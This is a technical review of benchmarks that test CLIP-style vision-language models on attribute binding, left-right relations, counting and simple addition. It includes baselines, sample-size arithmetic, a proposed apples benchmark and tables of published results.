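| Baseline | How to run it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Divide one by the number of options | The lowest useful reference point |
| Caption only | Have a language model choose the more probable caption | Whether the wording gives away the answer |
| Bag of concepts | Assume perfect recognition and no other knowledge | How far recognition alone goes |
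| Untrained encoder | Train a probe on a network of the same design with random weights | How much a probe can extract without anything CLIP learned |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings | Whether the embedding holds the information at all |
| People | Ask several people about each item | Whether the items are clear |

A bag-of-concepts model, which recognizes concepts without binding them, often scores above chance. In the two-object task of *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, two of the four wrong phrases swap attributes between the objects and the other two are random. A model with perfect recognition but no binding could usually reject the random phrases and guess among the remaining three, which gives 33% instead of 20%. CLIP's 27% to 31% on the larger splits is therefore not evidence of binding. On the relational task, a model that ignores word order would identify the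 objects but have to guess the relation and which object comes first, which gives 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. The order-blind models trained for comparison scored almost exactly that.

For the human baseline on CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues took the majority vote of three people on each of 5,500 questions. Thrush and colleagues showed people one picture and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched, and at least ten people judged each combination. Their method is closer to what CLIP does, because CLIP also scores each picture-caption pair separately.

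### How many items a test needs

Suppose a model gets 53% of 500 two-way items right. The usual 95% interval for a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ items is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which here runs from about 49% to 57%. It includes 50%, so the result doesn't differ from guessing. To shrink the margin to 3 points takes

$$n\approx0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2\approx1{,}070$$

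items. Even then, a model with a true accuracy of 53% would show a significant result only about half the time, since its measured score is as likely to fall below 53% as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the test needs about 2,180 items.

Many existing tests are smaller. Subramanian and colleagues used 295 items for choosing captions and 227 for choosing images, with margins of error of about 5.7 and 6.5 points. These samples are large enough to show that CLIP does much worse on the spatial task than on the control, but not to tell 50% from 54%. The six CLIP models they tested gave twelve spatial scores between 43.4% and 52.9%. The lowest is significantly below 50% on its own, but one such result among twelve is unsurprising. SugarCrepe has only 246 items that swap two objects, for a margin of about 6 points.

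The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Scores for one picture with five wordings are not independent, so the formula should use the number of separately drawn items.

### An apples benchmark

Joseph suggested a baseline of this kind and gave two apples plus two apples as an example. In one design for such a baseline, every item has two pictures and two captions, and each caption is true of exactly one picture.

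| Task | The two pictures | The two captions | Variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | an apple; a pear | "an apple"; "a pear" | 3 pairs from apple, pear and orange |
| Order | a red apple left of a green one; the reverse | "a red apple to the left of a green apple"; "a green apple to the left of a red apple" | 3 pairs from red, green and yellow; "left" or "right" |
| Count | three apples; four apples | "three apples"; "four apples" | 6 pairs, from one and two to six and seven |
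| Count one colour | two red and three green apples; three red and two green | "two red apples"; "three red apples" | 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4; red or green in the captions |
| Add groups | two apples on the left and three on the right; one on the left and five on the right | "five apples"; "six apples" | 4 pairs of totals, from three and four to six and seven |

**Pictures.** Each picture is 224 by 224 pixels with a plain pale background. All apples come from one drawing, recoloured as needed. The program picks a new apple diameter between 24 and 34 pixels for each item and places the apples at random, at least 6 pixels apart, regardless of the patch grid. The counting task divides its pictures equally among the four combinations of size and region rules. The fixed region is a circle 180 pixels across, and the growing region reaches that size at seven apples. The tasks with two colours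 or two groups use only the two size rules, and the colour task applies them to each colour separately.

In the colour task, both pictures contain the same total number of apples, the same colours and the same two counts, so the model has to connect each count with its colour. Counting all the apples doesn't help, and neither does noticing that there are two of something and three of something else.

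In the group task, the groups stand in bands 90 pixels wide with a gap of 44 pixels between them. The splits prevent either group from giving away the total:

| Totals | Half of the items | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 2+1 and 1+3 | 1+2 and 2+2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2+2 and 1+4 | 1+3 and 2+3 |
| 5 and 6 | 2+3 and 1+5 | 1+4 and 3+3 |
| 6 and 7 | 3+3 and 2+5 | 1+5 and 3+4 |

In half of each set, the program swaps left and right. A model that used only the larger group would match pictures and captions correctly in about 63% of items, and one that used only the left group would do so in about 56%. A score near 63% would not show that the model uses both groups. The comparison with scattered apples uses the same four pairs of totals as the counting task.

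**Captions.** The two pictures in a pair share two captions, each right for one picture and wrong for the other. Each caption appears in four wordings: the phrase alone, and the phrase after "a photo of", "a drawing of" or "a picture showing". The matching scores are averages over the four wordings. The plural ending alone could separate the captions for one and two apples, so that pair needs its own line in the results.

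**Number of items.** Each task has 2,400 items, divided equally among its variations, for a total of 12,000 items and 24,000 pictures. The margin of error for a task is 2 points, and a true gap of 3 points has more than an 80% chance of being detected. In the counting task, each pair of numbers has 400 items and a margin of error of about 5 points.

**Scoring.** The main result is the share of items with $d>0$, with ties counting as half. Guessing and a caption-only model score 50% on every task. A bag of concepts also scores 50%, except on naming, where it should be nearly perfect. The text, image and group scores are reported too, with chance levels of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6. The linear probe is trained on the fixed-size pictures and tested on the fixed-area ones, so that it can't succeed by measuring area. Three people judge 100 random items from each task, which also catches drawing mistakes.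 If CLIP fails the naming task, its other scores are weak evidence about counting or relations, because it may not recognise the drawings at all.

### Why not print the sum?

Drawing "2 + 2" in the picture and asking for "4", as Joseph's example might suggest, would test reading and symbolic arithmetic, because the picture would contain no objects to count. Printing a numeral next to real apples would also weaken the test, since a model could match the "4" to the caption and ignore the apples.

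A model may be able to judge an equation in a caption without using the picture. "Two apples plus two apples makes five apples" is false whatever the picture shows, so a language model could reject it from the text alone, just as it could reject "the grass eats the horse". The correct equation is true of every picture, and a model might prefer it only because it has seen those words more often. The caption should give only the total, "four apples", and the wrong caption should give an equally sensible total that is true of another picture, so that the answer depends on the picture.

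## Caption-matching tests of attribute binding and spatial relations

Several teams have run parts of such a graded series of tests on CLIP, some with rendered solids and some with photographs. Rendered solids give tighter control over the images but are less like CLIP's training data.

### Left and right in CLEVR-style scenes

ReCLIP, a system by Subramanian and colleagues, finds the object in a picture that a phrase describes. It isolates each candidate object, mainly by cropping, and uses CLIP to score each crop against the phrase. A crop doesn't show where the object is relative to the others, so for phrases like "the cat to the left of the dog", the team needed to know whether CLIP could judge relations from the whole picture.

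They tested this with the CLEVR-style scenes described earlier. The wrong phrase reversed a relation (left, right, front or behind) or, in the control task, named an absent object. In another version of each task, the model chose between two pictures for a single phrase. Every task had two options, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| CLIP model | Choose the phrase: spatial | Choose the phrase: control | Choose the picture: spatial | Choose the picture: control |
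|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 43.4 | 89.8 | 48.9 | 97.4 |
| RN50x16 | 51.2 | 89.8 | 50.2 | 96.5 |
| RN50x64 | 47.8 | 94.6 | 51.5 | 97.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 48.5 | 95.3 | 48.9 | 96.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.5 | 92.5 | 50.2 | 96.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.9 | 96.3 | 50.7 | 94.3 |

Larger models did no better on relations. ALBEF, which combines image and text in shared layers before scoring them, gave similar results. For relations, the team then replaced CLIP with rules that compare the positions of the objects' bounding boxes.

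The control task requires only recognition, so the gap in performance doesn't show which other ability CLIP lacks. Recognising "left" doesn't help, because any scene with two objects side by side has one on the left and one on the right. The model has to attach "left" to the sphere and "right" to the cylinder, so the relation task also requires binding. Tests with colours and shapes show whether CLIP can bind attributes to objects when position doesn't matter.

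### Attaching colours to shapes

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, CLIP picked the right phrase out of five at least 92% of the time when the picture showed one solid. When the picture showed two, CLIP did no better than a bag-of-concepts model, and 98% of its errors on the held-out combinations still had either the colour or the shape right.

The team also replaced CLIP's text encoder with simpler models that build a phrase from its words by a fixed rule. Researchers in linguistics developed these rules to combine word vectors the way grammar combines words. Each model learns a vector or matrix for every word so that the phrases match CLIP's frozen image embeddings. In the table, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $\circledast$ is circular convolution, which blends two vectors into one of the same length: $(\mathbf a\circledast\mathbf b)_i=\sum_j a_j b_{i-j}$, with indices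 that wrap around. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the training combinations, then on the held-out ones. Guessing gives 20%.

| Text side | How it builds "red cube" | One object | Two objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | text encoder | 94.2 / 92.4 | 27.0 / 31.4 | 26.8 / 0.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | text encoder | 99.0 / 78.5 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 49.6 / 0.0 |
| CLIP, only the word vectors tuned | text encoder | 95.0 / 88.7 | 37.6 / 11.2 | 30.4 / 0.0 |
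| Addition | $\mathbf{red}+\mathbf{cube}$ | 99.8 / 85.2 | 32.5 / 21.4 | 25.4 / 25.5 |
| Multiplication | $\mathbf{red}\odot\mathbf{cube}$ | 43.3 / 5.4 | 86.7 / 0.1 | 25.7 / 25.8 |
| Convolution | $\mathbf{red}\circledast\mathbf{cube}$ | 41.1 / 4.1 | 46.3 / 0.3 | 24.8 / 25.0 |
| Type-logical | $R_{\text{red}}\,\mathbf{cube}$, a matrix times a vector | 100.0 / 0.9 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 67.2 / 0.0 |
| Role-filler | $\mathbf{red}\circledast\mathbf r_{\text{adj}}+\mathbf{cube}\circledast\mathbf r_{\text{noun}}$ | 98.9 / 80.6 | 25.2 / 20.4 | 25.2 / 22.8 |

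None of the rules solved the two-object task. The addition and role-filler models had little chance, because both score "red cube" by adding a part for "red" to a part for "cube" (apart from a rescaling for the length of the phrase vector). The earlier example with a red cube and a blue sphere showed that scores of that form can't express binding. The type-logical model is more flexible, because its matrix for "red" can act differently on each shape. It got 99.4% of the training combinations right but almost none of the held-out ones.

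How the team split the combinations helps explain this. In training, cubes are only blue, gray or yellow, cylinders are only purple, red or cyan, and spheres can be any colour. If both objects in every training picture come from these combinations, there are 51 possible pairs that differ in both shape and colour. In 39 of them, a list of the colours and shapes is enough to work out which colour belongs to which shape. For example, if a picture contains a cube, a sphere, something blue and something red, the cube must be blue, because red cubes never occur in training. A model can therefore get most of the training set right by learning which combinations occur.

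The held-out pictures reverse the palettes, showing, for example, a red cube and a blue cylinder. A model that relies on the training palettes will pick "blue cube" or "red cylinder" and be wrong nearly every time, as the fine-tuned and type-logical models were. Relying on the palettes alone wouldn't produce the type-logical model's 99.4% training accuracy, so it must also have used some binding information in the image embeddings or memorised individual pictures.

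Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, suggest another cause. The held-out phrases served as wrong answers during training, so CLIP may have learned to score them low. When Pearson and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with true captions only, it got 23% of their held-out two-object items right, which is far above 0.3% but still about chance.

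Their benchmark adds cones to the shapes and compares CLIP with two other kinds of model. ViLT is a single transformer that processes the words and the image patches together. Diffusion Classifier uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to the test picture, measures how well the generator predicts that noise given each caption, and chooses the caption with the smallest error.

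CLIP's accuracy on the same pictures depended heavily on which wrong captions it was offered. When frozen CLIP chose among three phrases, none of which swapped the objects' colours and shapes, it was right on 85% of the two-object pictures with training combinations, where guessing gives 33%. Its accuracy fell to 22% when it chose among five phrases, two of which paired the colour of one object with the shape of the other. The next table gives results for the five-phrase tests, where guessing gives 20%. Each cell shows accuracy on training combinations, then on held-out ones.

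| Model | Colours and shapes | Left and right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen | 21.6 / 34.3 | 27.4 / 25.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 76.4 / 23.4 | 72.2 / 34.8 |
| ViLT, frozen | 32.7 / 29.1 | 16.6 / 26.5 |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 99.9 / 83.5 | 22.5 / 25.5 |
| Diffusion Classifier, frozen | 34.6 / 39.3 | 21.5 / 24.5 |
| Diffusion Classifier, fine-tuned | 51.9 / 73.0 | 34.7 / 38.3 |

Frozen CLIP's errors on the training combinations are close to those of a model whose score is just a colour part plus a shape part. Such a model picks the right phrase only if it scores the right colour above the other object's colour and the right shape above the other object's shape. If the two comparisons are independent, it picks the right phrase 25% of the time and each of the two mixed phrases, which pair one object's colour with the other's shape, 37.5% of the time. CLIP picked the right phrase 21.6% of the time,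 the one with the wrong colour 36.0%, and the one with the wrong shape 37.4%. The fit is looser on the held-out combinations, where the corresponding figures were 34.3%, 22.1% and 30.0%.

By the same reasoning, a model can be right half the time without any binding. This happens to an additive model if one object is so prominent that both its colour and its shape score higher, and the test asks about each object equally often. Only ViLT and Diffusion Classifier clearly beat 50% on new combinations, both after fine-tuning. Pearson and colleagues suspect that Diffusion Classifier's 73% partly reflects an easier mix of colours in the held-out set. ViLT's 83.5% suggests that processing the image and the caption together makes binding easier to learn, though it comes from a single small dataset.

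### Relations between the same solids

In the relational task of *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, the addition, multiplication and convolution models ignore the order of subject and object. The type-logical model can tell the two orders apart because it multiplies the subject's vector by the object's transformed vector. It reached 67% on the training combinations but 0% on the held-out ones, so although it could represent order, it did not learn a rule that generalized to new pairs.

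Pearson and colleagues kept only the relations left and right, because even people often found it hard to tell which object was further forward. The incorrect phrases were the correct phrase with its relation reversed, the correct phrase with its shapes swapped, and two random labels. No frozen model did much better than guessing. Fine-tuned CLIP learned many of the training combinations but scored 34.8% on new ones, with a standard deviation of 16 points across three runs. It had scored 94.1% when the incorrect phrases came only from other held-out labels, without deliberate swaps.

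ViLT learned to bind colours to shapes but scored only 22.5% on the left-right combinations it had trained on. A lack of training data may be part of the reason, because ViLT had 440 pictures for relations and 7,440 for colours and shapes.

To investigate why CLIP struggled, Pearson and colleagues plotted its embeddings with t-SNE, a method that places long vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to be close together. Phrases that named the same two shapes clustered together. The nearest neighbours of "cube left sphere" were "sphere left cube", "cube right sphere" and "sphere right cube", and only the last of these means the same thing. Fine-tuning separated the two meanings for cubes and spheres but not for most other pairs. The image embeddings mostly clustered well by arrangement, though images with the same shapes in reverse order were often close together.

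These plots suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the text embeddings, but t-SNE distorts distances, and a small difference between two embeddings can still determine which caption scores higher. A more direct test would compare the binding margin for each pair of phrases with how much scores vary between images.

Diffusion Classifier can't show whether the text encoder causes the failures, because Stable Diffusion also uses a CLIP text encoder to represent the caption. After fine-tuning on relations, Stable Diffusion drew the cylinder to the left of the cone whether the caption put it on the left or on the right.

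### Would photographs help?

CLIP might do badly on these tests because rendered solids look unlike its training photographs. The controls show that CLIP recognises the solids, but this only partly answers the objection, because binding and relations could be more sensitive to unfamiliar images than recognition is. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* suggests that realistic images might give different results.

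Tests of relations with photographs give similar results. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) used a tripod to photograph pairs of household objects, moving the objects between shots and changing little else. Their set, What'sUp, has 820 photographs in groups of four. One group might show a mug on, under, left of and right of a table, and another might show two objects on a tabletop with one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. The model has to choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Kamath and colleagues also selected 2,687 photographs from COCO and 1,451 from GQA, another photo collection, with two captions for each. This table shows percentage accuracies for some of the 18 models they tested.

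| Model | What'sUp | COCO photos | GQA photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 47.3 |
| CoCa, trained to match and write captions | 29.4 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| X-VLM, fine-tuned on COCO | 42.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on visual questions | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| People (estimated from 100 items per set) | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

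As a control, the team recoloured 25 of the objects red, yellow, green or blue and wrote captions that differed only in the colour. Four versions of CLIP chose the right colour every time, so CLIP's failure with prepositions doesn't come from unfamiliar pictures or from having to choose among four similar captions. However, the control involves only one colour at a time, so it tests recognition but not binding.

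The evidence from photographs is weaker for binding. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark called ARO from photographs with labelled objects, attributes and relations. Its attribute task has 28,748 items with two captions each, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP's ViT-B/32 chose the right caption 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's poor, especially since a language model could do much better from the captions alone. The odd wording also makes it hard to tell how much of the 12 points above chance comes from binding.

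ARO also shows that CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order. In another task, CLIP must pick a photograph's original caption over four scrambled versions. It scored 46% on captions from COCO and 59% on captions from Flickr30k, another photo collection, against a chance level of 20%. A strict bag-of-words model would give all five captions the same score. CLIP's matching score therefore depends on whether a caption is well formed, though it barely depends on who is doing what to whom.

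Word order matters less for finding the right caption among thousands. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in COCO's captions, CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34% of the images, compared with 50% for the original captions. They describe the losses from shuffling as marginal for most models. CLIP's loss of about a third of its accuracy seems larger than that, but the result does show how often recognition alone is enough to find the right caption.

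On Winoground, Thrush and colleagues found a group score of 8.0% for CLIP and 85.5% for people. CLIP's text score was 34.8% on items that swap objects, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart", and 22.8% on items that swap relations, where chance is 25%. This split doesn't separate binding from spatial relations, because the relation swaps include adjectives and verbs as well as prepositions. Many items also require other skills. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites findings that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

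On Winoground, CLIP did worst on pairs of pictures from the same photo series, which typically share people, background and lighting. Its image score on these pairs was zero, meaning it never picked the right picture for both captions. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the image encoder may not separate such similar pictures well enough. Part of CLIP's failure on Winoground may therefore come from how it encodes images rather than how it matches words to roles.

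Newer contrastive models seem to share CLIP's weakness, though the evidence is less direct. Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues tested ten models in *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*. These included SigLIP, which scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch, and MetaCLIP, an attempt to reproduce CLIP with carefully selected training data. For each photograph, they replaced either the relation or an object in a true caption with something unlikely, such as changing the relation in "a sidewalk next to street" to make "a sidewalk has street". All the models did better when an object changed than when the relation did.

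In another test, with two pictures and two captions, all but two of the models scored on average about twice as high when the objects differed as when the same object had opposite attributes, such as a small dog and a big dog. The exceptions, BridgeTower and BLIP2, aren't plain dual encoders. These tests put new words into the captions instead of rearranging the old ones, so they measure recognition of relations and attributes more than binding. Schiappa and colleagues also rely partly on the model's confidence, which depends on each model's temperature and isn't a reliable guide to accuracy.

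### Binding and position can fail separately

CLIP fails at both binding and relations, so its failure at relations might just be another failure of binding. Other models in the ARO tests show that a model can fail at one without failing at the other. BLIP and X-VLM have layers that combine the caption with the image. The table shows percentage accuracies on items with two captions, where the wrong caption swaps the attributes or the objects.

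| Task | Items | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 28,748 | 62 | 88 | 87 |
| "on" | 1,684 | 52 | 76 | 86 |
| "behind" | 574 | 56 | 77 | 82 |
| "to the left of" | 7,741 | 49 | 51 | 52 |
| "to the right of" | 7,741 | 49 | 49 | 52 |

BLIP and X-VLM did well on attributes and some relations, but were close to chance on left and right. Some of their success may come from the wording, since "the table is on the cup" sounds wrong even without a picture. Wording rarely helps with left and right, because swapping the two objects usually leaves an equally sensible sentence. Left and right make up nearly two thirds of the relation items. CLIP's 59% average doesn't reflect this, because it weights all 48 relations equally, whether they have ten items or thousands.

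CLIP also seems to have trouble with position when a caption mentions only one object. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, some of the COCO and GQA photographs come with captions that place a single object on the left or right of the picture. The 18 models didn't do consistently better on these captions than on captions with two objects, even though there was no second object to confuse with the first, so binding can't be the only problem.

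Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's image embeddings encode position consistently. They took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of a mug under the table, and added that of a bowl under the table. If "on" and "under" differed consistently, the result should lie closest to the embedding of a bowl on the table. This worked for 9% of 7,200 combinations, averaged over four versions of CLIP, compared with 61% when the pictures differed in colour. Guessing among the four candidates would give 25%. The score for position may be below chance because the sum includes one of the wrong candidates, the bowl under the table, which pulls the result towards it. Still, the gap between position and colour suggests that CLIP's image embeddings encode position much less regularly, though a trained probe might still recover it.

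## Caption-matching tests of counting and simple sums

Counting objects of a single kind doesn't require binding or telling left from right, so CLIP could fail the tests above and still be able to count. Its low score on CLEVR Counts didn't settle whether it can, partly because those images look so unlike its training data. Photographs with ordinary captions are a fairer test because they are more like that data.

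### A counting test made from web photographs

Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, built the CountBench test from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. Numbers in captions often give an age, a time or an address instead of a count. To filter these out, they kept only captions with a spelled-out number from "two" to "ten", since digits and larger numbers mostly belonged to dates and addresses. They then ran an object detector on each image and kept it only if the most common kind of object appeared as many times as the caption stated.

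This left more than 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". After removing some of the images for the more common numbers and checking the remaining images by hand, the team had 60 images for each number, or 540 in all. The captions are the originals from the web, such as "three purebred chihuahuas running on the beach".

For each image, the model scores nine versions of the caption that differ only in the number word, and the version with the highest score is its answer. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was right 31.7% of the time, and its answers were off by 1.53 on average. Always answering "six" would be off by 2.22, so CLIP seems to have a rough sense of quantity. BASIC-S, another contrastive model, was off by 2.13, barely better than always answering "six".

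### A loss that depends on the number

In ordinary contrastive training, the word "dogs" is usually enough to match "five dogs" to its picture, so the model gains little from attending to "five". Paiss and colleagues added a loss that the model can't reduce by recognising the dogs. For each picture $x_k$ with a true caption $y_k$, they made a false caption $y'_k$ by replacing the number with a different one chosen at random. The added loss over $N$ such pictures is

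$$L_{\text{count}}=-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(x_k)^\top g(y_k)}}{e^{f(x_k)^\top g(y_k)}+e^{f(x_k)^\top g(y'_k)}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

where $\delta_k=f(x_k)^\top\big(g(y_k)-g(y'_k)\big)$ is the lead of the true caption over the false one. It plays the same role for counting as the binding margin does for binding. If the two captions score the same, the picture contributes $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the sum, and the contribution shrinks as the true caption pulls ahead.

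The total loss was $L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{count}}$, with $\lambda=1$. The team trained existing models for another 20,000 steps on batches of 32,768 pairs. One pair in 32 came from a counting set, which they built with the same filtering method as CountBench but from different data. The rest were general web pairs, which helped the models keep their other abilities.

The counting set needed balancing too, because the filter had found about 1,000 times as many pictures for "two" as for "ten". On such data, a model could lower the loss by always preferring "two" to "ten", whatever the picture showed. The team used about 37,000 pictures for each number from two to six and all the available pictures for the higher numbers, from about 7,000 for seven down to 1,500 for ten.

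The table shows CountBench results for different versions of the training. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy, then the average distance between the predicted and true counts.

| Training | CLIP ViT-B/32 | BASIC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7 / 1.53 | 18.0 / 2.13 |
| More training on general web pairs | 32.9 / 1.44 | 22.8 / 2.02 |
| Counting set, without the counting loss | 44.3 / 0.97 | 30.6 / 1.29 |
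| Counting loss, with captions the detector had not checked | 49.8 / 1.28 | 28.7 / 1.87 |
| Counting loss and counting set | 75.9 / 0.49 | 69.0 / 0.64 |

Compared with more training on general web pairs, the checked captions alone raised CLIP's score by 11 points, the loss on unchecked captions raised it by 17, and the two together raised it by 43. Unchecked captions probably hurt because many of them give the wrong number. CLIP's other abilities declined little on most of the team's benchmarks. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 64%, but accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, fell from 45% to 38%. About half of that drop also occurred with general web pairs alone.

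The result shows that a dual encoder can distinguish the numbers from two to ten, at least in pictures like these, using one vector per image and one per caption. CLIP's original failure must therefore come largely from its training.

However, these pictures may be easier than most, because they had all passed the object detector, which favours clearly visible, separate objects. In both the training set and CountBench, many of the pictures with higher numbers show flat collections of items instead of real scenes. The team did not test numbers above ten.

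### A replication with a hundredth of the data

Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, tried to reproduce the result with far less computing power. They searched 2 million LAION images and found about 2,000 that passed the filter, compared with roughly 200,000 in the original counting set. Their batches held only five pairs each, one of which came from the counting set. About 30 of CountBench's 540 images were no longer online, and Paiss and colleagues told them that company policy prevented sharing the files.

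The original ViT-B/32 scored 27.5% in their version of the test. After training with the original loss, it scored 22.6%, or 25.9% at its best point during training. They then gave rarer numbers more weight and compared the true caption with all eight false numbers at once instead of a single random one. The best combination reached 28.9%, about seven more pictures than the original model got right. The margin of error is about 4 points, so this is not evidence of improvement, especially since 28.9% was the best score across eleven configurations and many points in training. By the end of training, all eleven scored below the original model.

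This doesn't contradict the original result, because the conditions were so different. The replication had fewer than 20 pictures for each number from seven to ten, and its batches of five gave the ordinary contrastive loss only four wrong captions per picture. Its result does suggest that the added loss needs a lot of data, and the gain to 76% still hasn't been independently confirmed at the original scale.

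### Which encoder loses the number?

A wrong answer on CountBench could come from either encoder. Write $\hat f(x)$ and $\hat g(y)$ for the embeddings scaled to length 1, and let $y_3$ and $y_4$ be captions that differ only in saying "three" or "four". The lead of one over the other is

$$m(x,y_3)-m(x,y_4)=\hat f(x)^\top\big(\hat g(y_3)-\hat g(y_4)\big)\;\le\;\big\|\hat g(y_3)-\hat g(y_4)\big\|$$

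If the text encoder gives the two captions nearly identical embeddings, they will get similar scores for any image. Even when the caption embeddings differ, adding a fourth object has to change the image embedding along the direction of that difference.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, examined both the text and image encoders of nine CLIP models. They compared the text encoder's embeddings of 25 number words between zero and a hundred with its embeddings of "fewer" and "more". The similarity did not rise or fall steadily with the number, and "zero" was the closest word to both. Most of the models had peaks and dips at the same words, which suggests a common cause in the training data or method. Words for neighbouring numbers also had similar embeddings, so the lead described above has to be small.

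One test of the image encoder used pictures with different numbers of randomly placed circles, and their embeddings were all close together. Another test matched the same pictures to the words "fewer" and "more". For most models, the scores hardly changed with the number of circles. The scores of the two ViT-L models changed more, but in the same way for both words.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both encoders are at fault. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because a picture of seven circles shows neither "fewer" nor "more" unless there is something to compare it with. A small distance between image embeddings also doesn't mean that the number is missing, since even a tiny difference in matching score can reflect a real preference. The study never matched pictures to captions with specific numbers, so it can't show which counts CLIP prefers, though it is sometimes read as showing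 that CLIP prefers certain counts. Its one example of a preferred number comes from Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP text encoder and mostly drew seven pandas when asked for five.

Paiss and colleagues' work offers some further evidence about the text encoder. They trained two copies of Imagen, Google's image generator, one with the text encoder of the original CLIP ViT-L/14 and one with the encoder from their counting version. They asked both for two to ten of various objects, such as dogs and cars. The first drew the right number 20% of the time and the second 50%. Imagen does not use CLIP's image encoder, so the original text encoder probably conveyed numbers poorly. But the second generator's training apparently also included the counting set, which may explain some of the gain. One could separate the effects of the two encoders by training one with the counting loss while the other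 is frozen, then swapping their roles.

### Cues that can replace counting

Even a high score on CountBench wouldn't prove that a model counts. CountBench doesn't hold the covered area or the density constant, as the controls described earlier would. The objects' layout can also hint at the number. Paiss and colleagues report that their improved model failed on some pictures whose objects were arranged in grids typical of other counts, which suggests that the model had partly learned what a set of nine or ten tends to look like.

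The team computed relevancy maps, which estimate how much each image patch and each word contributes to the matching score. The original CLIP relied mainly on a single instance of the object, while the improved model relied on all of them and gave the number word more weight. The improved model's maps are consistent with counting, but a model that added up the area of all the objects would produce similar ones.

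CountBench rules out some cues in the captions. Every number is at least two, so the plural ending can't help. Each number is equally common, so a model gains nothing by favouring one answer everywhere. But a model could still use knowledge of how many of something there usually are. One CountBench caption describes a "serving spoon set of six", and another mentions the seven moai at Ahu Akivi, a row of statues on Easter Island that a model might recognise without counting. Testing a language model on the nine captions alone, without the image, would show how much such knowledge helps.

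Printed numbers are another possible cue. When Paiss and colleagues searched for "nine hearts" with the original CLIP, it returned a picture of eleven hearts with the numeral 9 on it.

The influence of typical numbers is clearest in models that answer in words. For *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues generated 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one altered to show an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They checked every pair by hand and asked 16 models to count the part. The models were right 91.6% of the time on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones did.

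A score on the normal pictures alone would not have tested counting. Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had the highest score on those pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The same pairs of normal and altered pictures would work for CLIP, with "a rabbit with two ears" and "a rabbit with four ears" as captions. A preference for the usual number would cancel out across each pair.

### Adding groups

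The closest published test to adding two groups of apples is CLEVR-Math (Dahlgren Lindström and Abraham, 2022), which is made from CLEVR's scenes. Its questions describe a change to the scene, and the model has to give the result. For example, one question about a scene with 9 objects is "Take away 2 matte cylinders. How many objects are left?", and the answer is 7. In an addition question, one of the two numbers comes from the picture and the other from the text.

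CLIP can't answer such questions by matching captions, so Dahlgren Lindström and Abraham added a classifier that takes CLIP's embeddings of the question and the image and picks a number from zero to ten. They trained the classifier and CLIP together on thousands of examples. They compared this model with NS-VQA, which translates the question into a program and runs it on a list of the scene's objects. They gave NS-VQA the true list, so it did not need to process the image.

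| Question type | CLIP with a classifier | NS-VQA with the true scene |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 57.0% | 97.8% |
| Subtraction | 30.2% | 99.5% |
| Two steps | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| Two steps, after training on single steps only | 23.8% | 26.7% |
| All questions | 34.6% | 88.4% |

The wording of the questions may explain much of CLIP's 57% on addition. One of the two addition templates adds, for example, three large red metal cubes and then asks how many large red metal cubes there are. The picture will seldom contain more than one object of that exact kind, because CLEVR has so many kinds. A model that read the "three" and answered three or four would usually be right without doing much counting. Subtraction questions often give no number, as in "Remove all gray spheres. How many spheres are there?", and CLIP did much worse on subtraction.

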